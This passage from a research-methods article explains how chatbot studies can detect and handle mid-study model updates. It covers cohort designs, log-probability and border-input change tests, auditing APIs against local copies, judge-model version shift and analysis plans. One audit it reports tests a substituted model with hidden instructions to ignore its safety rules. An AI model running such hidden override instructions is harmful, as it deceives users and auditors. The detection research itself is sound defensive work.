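With more cohorts, researchers can more easily check whether updates affect new and established users differently, but each cohort is smaller. Estimating a separate effect for each length of exposure also requires a larger sample. In *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies* (2025), Kenny, Voldal and colleagues calculated that researchers would typically need 2.5 to 3 times as many people per ward and period as with the standard model, even when the effect does not change.

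The effects of long exposure take the largest samples to estimate. In a typical trial with six starting dates, estimating the effect after one period required about 100 people per ward in each period, while estimating it after six required nearly 800, because all six groups reach the first period of exposure but only one reaches the sixth.

Measuring people before anyone starts is a cheaper way to gain precision. Kenny and colleagues found that one extra measurement at the beginning could raise a trial's statistical power by about 8 per cent, and three by 18 per cent, while extra measurements at the end helped very little.

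Surveying the same people repeatedly can let researchers detect much smaller gaps between cohorts. With 500 people in each of two cohorts, and 80 per cent of the variation lying between people, researchers could reliably detect a gap of 0.18 standard deviations from a single survey. If they averaged five surveys that both cohorts took and subtracted each person's score from before the first cohort started, they could detect a gap of about 0.09.

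Researchers can also randomly assign some of the people in each weekly cohort to a control group that goes without the chatbot. The difference between AI users and controls in the cohort that starts in week *c* is *f*(*s*) + *u*(*c* + *s*), where *u* again stands for changes that reach people only through the chatbot. Holidays cancel out, and so do lasting differences between people who join early and late. Comparing these differences across cohorts on the same date separates the effect of time using the chatbot from the effect of updates, even with rolling recruitment, as long as early and late joiners respond to the chatbot in the same way. This design is often easier than recruiting everyone in advance, but many participants never get the chatbot during the study.

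A smaller group that stays untreated until the end can help too. *Adequacy radii* considers a trial with 24 wards and five periods, in which the exposure-time analysis has 2.27 times the variance of the standard one. Keeping four of the wards untreated until the end reduces the ratio to 1.52.

People waiting to start may use AI anyway. Suppose a fifth of the late cohort start using a similar chatbot on the day the early cohort begins. They have as much experience as the early cohort, so the gap between the cohorts shrinks from 2 points to 1.6, and use appears to add 0.4 points a week instead of 0.5.

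Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping the wait short and asking people every week which AI systems they have used. When nearly everyone in the population already uses AI, a late start can only delay access to the study's own chatbot. The cohorts then differ in how long they have used that chatbot, but not necessarily in how long they have used AI.

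## How can researchers detect a mid-study change and analyse the data afterwards?

Staggered enrolment can separate the effect of an update from the effect of use, but the analysis is much easier if researchers know when an update happened. Providers don't announce every change, so researchers have to test the chatbot throughout the study.

The basic method is to send the chatbot the same prompts every day and compare each day's answers with those from the first day. The answers will differ even if the chatbot hasn't changed, because chatbots choose words partly at random. Researchers therefore test whether both sets of answers could have come from the same probability distribution. They measure the difference between the sets with a single number, the test statistic. Then, in a permutation test like Vasilyev's, they repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two days and count how often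 the statistic is at least as large as the original.

### From a hundred questions to a single letter

Researchers can check for a mid-study change in almost any chatbot, including a consumer app, by asking it the same set of ordinary questions every day. They can then compare the answers from different days on average length, accuracy, warmth or anything else they can score.

Researchers also need to know how small a change their questions can detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, suggests testing the questions on known differences. Two samples from the same model should show a difference of about zero, and copies of a model deliberately altered by larger and larger known amounts should show larger and larger differences. If researchers then find no change during a study, they can say how large a change they might have missed.

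Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two traits, with six wordings of every question, and could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. A single score across all traits would have missed the changes, because they were mostly in a few traits. Researchers who study companionship should therefore score warmth, flattery and willingness to disagree separately.

The settings used in a test can also affect whether it detects a change. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, up to three-quarters of it harmful, and the model's answers looked no different from those of a copy trained only on correct advice. The difference appeared when Kaplan turned off the reasoning that the model does before answering. Researchers should therefore test with the settings their participants use.

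Whole questions are expensive to ask every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, needed only the letter "x". They sent it as a prompt and asked for one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These numbers hold far more information than the token itself, but they vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over several. If *a*ᵢ is the average for token *i* on the first day, *b*ᵢ is the average today, and *n* tokens appear in the lists, the statistic is

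*S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|) / *n*

Few services supply these numbers. On OpenRouter, where an endpoint is one model offered by one company, only 23 per cent of the endpoints that responded supplied them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that uses only the model's reply. At the lowest temperature setting, a model begins its answer to most prompts with the same word every time. For a few prompts, called border inputs, two words are almost exactly tied, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. The researchers found these prompts by sending random one-token inputs three times each and keeping those that produced more than one reply. At least 73 per cent of the 131 endpoints they searched had at least one such prompt.

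The statistic is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in how often each word appears. If two words each appeared half the time on the first day and only one appears now, the distance is 0.5.

Both teams tested their methods on slightly altered copies of open-weight models. They reported the AUC, which is the probability that the test statistic is higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

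| Test | AUC | Cost of checking hourly for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs (five prompts, three replies each) | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The border-input figure comes from a larger set of models, so small differences in AUC mean little. The differences in cost are real, but an eight-week study could run the algebra questions once a day for about $2, so cost is a serious obstacle only for people who monitor many models at once.

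A permutation test lets researchers choose the false-alarm rate. The simplest version of the border-input test raises an alarm whenever a word seen on one day is missing on the other. If an unchanged model picks between two words with equal probability, three replies to one prompt will all be the same on one day in four, causing a false alarm. With ten replies, the rate falls to one day in 512. Averaging the distance over several prompts also helps.

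The fourth method compares the service with a trusted copy of the model instead of with its own past. In Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, the researchers send 100 prompts to the service, once each, and 100 times each to a copy on their own machine. They score every answer by how predictable its words are to the local copy, then find where the service's answer ranks among the local ones. If the two models are the same, these ranks, expressed as fractions *r* between 0 and 1, should be spread evenly. With the *n* ranks in ascending order, the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they are from even:

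ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ]²

To measure the test's power, Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests answered by an altered model from none to all and averaged the probability of detection over that range. This average was 86 to 90 per cent when the altered model had hidden instructions to ignore its safety rules, 39 to 64 per cent when it was compressed to 4 bits per weight, and only 5 to 13 per cent when it was compressed to 8 bits, which is hardly better than chance. When the same model ran on a different type of chip, the test raised a false alarm 6 to 9 per cent of the time, slightly above the intended 5 per cent.

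Each test requires at most 3,000 tokens from the service, which costs a few cents, but the researchers also need the model's weights and a machine that can run them, so they can't use this method on ChatGPT or Claude. For open-weight models, it can show that a service was never running the published model properly, which the other three tests can't do because they use the first day as their baseline.

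### How often rented models change

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to check 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's 24 replies with the previous day's and reported a change only if the resulting statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, but most are unconfirmed. Two providers declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

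The total equals 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or about a 12 per cent chance of at least one change during an eight-week study. Smaller changes probably went undetected because the threshold was high.

Open-weight models made up a large share partly because 152 of the monitored endpoints belonged to companies that mainly rent out such models. But the rate of change was also higher at those companies, at about 1.1 changes a year, compared with 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure combined. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no change in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. A researcher who rents an open-weight model because its weights are public may therefore get a less stable chatbot than a researcher who requests a dated snapshot from OpenAI.

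The border-input test found changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, a higher rate, although the researchers had chosen cheap endpoints. The public changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirms one of the eight changes. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different Mistral model with 14 billion parameters.

### Testing every day

A daily test at the 5 per cent level would produce an average of 2.8 false alarms in an eight-week study of a chatbot that never changed. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 94 per cent. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) repeated a standard test after every new observation, and the test raised an alarm in 75 per cent of simulated runs in which nothing had changed.

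The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing 5 per cent by 56 days gives about 0.09 per cent a day, which keeps the risk of any false alarm in the study at or below 5 per cent. The permutation test then needs several thousand shuffles, because 1,000 are too few to measure a probability that small.

Li instead uses a running bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor after each new observation. If the claim is true, the factor averages at most 1, and the stake has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, however often the researchers look. Li limited the chance of a false alarm to 10 per cent, and false alarms occurred in 3 per cent of runs.

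*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. A company that wants to fix a fault can't wait long, but most researchers can, because they need the date of a change only when they analyse the data. By then they have weeks of answers from before and after it.

### What the tests miss in consumer apps

Consumer apps don't usually show log-probabilities or let users set the temperature, so researchers who study them can only test for changes by asking ordinary questions. Testing the same company's API is a poor substitute, because the app has its own system prompt, tools and routing.

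Test prompts should resemble what participants write, because a router might send a one-line question to a small, fast model and a long description of a bad week to a larger one. Researchers also need several test accounts. If a fault persistently affected 16 per cent of accounts, researchers would have an 84 per cent chance of missing it with one test account and a 17 per cent chance with ten.

Test accounts with no history won't reveal changes to the chatbot's memory, but an account that builds up history will get different answers over time even if the provider changes nothing. One solution is to stagger the test accounts like participants, opening a new one each week and running each through the same scripted conversations. If a later account gets different answers in its third week than the first account did in its third week, the chatbot has probably changed.

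These tests can also be too sensitive. Log-probability tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning, a change that no participant would notice. In one of the 37 cases, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the service splits text into tokens. After an alarm, researchers should therefore check for changes in behaviour that could plausibly affect the outcome, such as how often the chatbot encourages people to see their friends. Even a clear change in behaviour may have no effect on loneliness, and researchers can find out only from participants' data.

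### When the scorer changes

A language model that scores the conversations needs the same checks as the chatbot, since an update to the scorer can look like a change in the participants.

To measure how much scores can change between model versions, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma was stricter on a small set of test items, but on the main pool the difference was much smaller and no longer clear. The newer Mistral gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different, specific comment on each one.

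A shift of a third of a standard deviation could obscure the effects in a chatbot study. If it occurred in week 5 of a study with scores from week 0 to week 8, it would add about 0.06 standard deviations a week to the slope of a fitted straight line, or 0.44 over the whole study.

A control group would remove such a shift only if it also had conversations to score and the shift was the same in both groups. Subtracting the average difference between the two versions isn't enough either, because the new version may rank items differently. Changing the scorer replaced 37 to 59 per cent of the proposals in the top 30 per cent. Scoring twice with the same version would also have replaced some, but the new version added 12 to 35 percentage points to that share. For Qwen and Gemma, a straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones explained less than 8 per cent of the variation in how individual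 scores changed.

The best remedy is to keep every transcript and score them all at the end with one fixed model, in shuffled order. An open-weight model on the team's own machine is ideal, because other researchers can use the same model later. Rescoring is usually affordable. If a thousand people talk to a chatbot once a day for eight weeks, scoring the resulting 56,000 conversations would cost about $90 at the prices Li reports, assuming each is around 600 tokens long.

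A fixed scorer can still be biased, but as Kaplan points out, the bias cancels in a before-and-after comparison if it is the same on both sides. The bias may change if the chatbot's style does. For example, if a scorer rates longer conversations as more intimate, its intimacy scores will rise after an update that makes the chatbot wordier, even if the conversations are no more intimate. Scoring only what the participants wrote reduces this problem, though people may also write differently to a wordier chatbot.

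Teams that need scores during the study, for example to notice participants in distress, can regularly rescore a set of old conversations that people have already rated. The conversations and human ratings stay the same, so a shift in the model's scores must come from the scorer. Li tested this method by replacing one version of Google's Gemini with another. With 200 rated items, and one rescored after every five new ones, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 items and less frequent rescoring, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Zhang and Yang suggest a check of about 200 calls to the model before switching scorers. If the new version bunches its scores together, researchers shouldn't use it. If it ranks items differently, they should rescore everything, and if it only shifts the average, they can correct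 for that.

### Planning the analysis

Researchers should decide how to handle a model change before they see any results. Otherwise they might unintentionally choose the analysis that gives the most interesting answer. To carry out the plan, they need a log of every version, the dates it was in use and, if the provider released it gradually, which participants had it when.

The simplest analysis is to split the data at the change and treat the two parts as studies of different systems, as Vasilyev advises for the Mistral results. In the earlier example, where use adds 0.5 points a week and an update adds 3 points from week 5, separate lines fitted to weeks 0 to 4 and weeks 5 to 8 both have a slope of 0.5, whereas a single line through all nine scores had a slope of 1.0.

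Adding a *version term* to the regression does almost the same thing in one step:

score = starting level + *b* × weeks of use + *d* × version

Here *version* is 0 before the update and 1 after it. The regression correctly estimates *b* as 0.5 and *d* as 3, but including *version* makes the estimate of *b* less precise. The precision of a slope depends on the sum of the weeks' squared distances from their mean. This sum is 60 for the full nine weeks, but only 10 + 5 = 15 when the distances are measured from the mean of each part. If the random errors are independent from week to week, the standard error of *b* doubles, and the study would need four times as many participants to restore the original precision.

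If everyone started on the same date, the version term works only because the analyst has assumed that the effect of use follows a straight line. If the model allows a separate effect for each week of use, the analyst cannot estimate *d*, because "after the update" and "in week 5 or later" describe the same scores. If use itself caused a jump in week 5, the straight-line model would wrongly attribute it to the update.

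If cohorts start at different times, researchers don't have to assume a straight-line trend, because they can compare people in the same week of use before and after the update. This comparison can't separate the effect of the update from that of a holiday in the same week unless there is a control group that the update doesn't reach. An update in the final week of a study leaves too little data afterwards for any of these methods. If the update changes how quickly dependence grows, a single term for the model version is wrong, and the analysis has to include the number of weeks each person spent on each version.

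Researchers should date the change from release notes or test prompts, never from the participants' scores. An analyst who looks for the week when loneliness jumped, and then adds a term for a new model version at that week, will remove real effects along with false ones.

A written plan could be as short as this:

| What the tests find | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| No change | Run the main analysis and report the smallest change the tests could have detected |
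| A change too small to affect relevant behaviour | Run the main analysis, then repeat it with a version term |
| A relevant change, with staggered cohorts | Add a version term and compare cohorts on either side |
| A relevant change, with one starting date | Report the results before the change separately, as the main estimate of the effect of time |
| The chatbot no longer delivers the treatment | Stop, or restart with new participants |

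Stopping the study early doesn't bias the results collected so far if the decision depends only on the chatbot, but it does if researchers stop because the participants' results look good. Researchers who stop in week 5 can still report a sound five-week study, though they won't learn what happens in week 8.

### Can an earlier trial show what an updated model would do?

Running a new trial after every update would be impractical. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) describe how to use data from an old trial to estimate upper and lower bounds on the effect of a new model. They developed the method with medical software in mind, such as an alarm that warns doctors of sepsis.

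Suppose an updated alarm is as accurate as the one in the trial and would make the same decision for 90 per cent of patients, of whom 70 per cent survived. Nobody has seen what happens to the other 10 per cent under the new decision, so overall survival with the updated alarm could be anywhere from 63 per cent, if all of them died, to 73 per cent, if all of them lived.

This reasoning assumes that the outcome has a known minimum and maximum, and that a model affects patients only through its outputs and overall performance. When two models give the same output, the better one must never lead to a worse outcome. Performance can matter even then, because doctors may trust a reliable alarm more and respond to it faster. There should also be a neutral output, such as no alarm, after which doctors act as if they had no software. If the original trial included two models, researchers can check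 some of these assumptions by comparing patients for whom both gave the same output.

Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* that the assumption about better models is likely to fail in most settings, because people who trust a model also follow it when it is wrong. They instead assume that trust helps when a prediction is correct and does harm when it is not. To use this approach, researchers must know the correct answer for each case, and the prediction must not influence that answer.

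Neither version of the method suits open-ended chat. Two versions of a chatbot rarely give the same reply, and the conversations diverge after the first difference. Without matching replies, the limits widen to the whole scale, so if loneliness is measured from 1 to 4, the limits for the updated chatbot would be 1 and 4. There is also no correct answer to a message from someone who feels lonely, and no single measure of performance on which a better score should lead people to trust the chatbot more and feel better as a result.

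Researchers could sort replies into types, such as listening, giving advice or suggesting a friend, and treat replies of the same type as identical. But a warm suggestion may affect people differently from a cold one, and an update could change the warmth of replies without changing their type. The method is more promising for a narrow feature, such as a system that controls whether a user sees a helpline number.

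Chen and Oberst's recommendation to include several models in the original trial does apply here. If researchers randomly assign people to two or three versions of a chatbot from the start and the results barely differ between versions, a similar update is less likely to overturn the findings.

### What a study report should record

Whatever design researchers choose, readers can judge the effect of changes only if the report includes:

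- the name of the product or model, its exact identifier and its settings, with the dates on which each cohort started and finished
- every known update or outage, its date, and which participants it reached
- the test prompts, how often and from which accounts the team sent them, the threshold for an alarm, and the smallest change they could have detected
- the model and instructions that scored the conversations, and the dates of scoring
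- the plan for handling a change, when the team wrote it, and any departure from it
- the results before and after each important change, as well as the overall result
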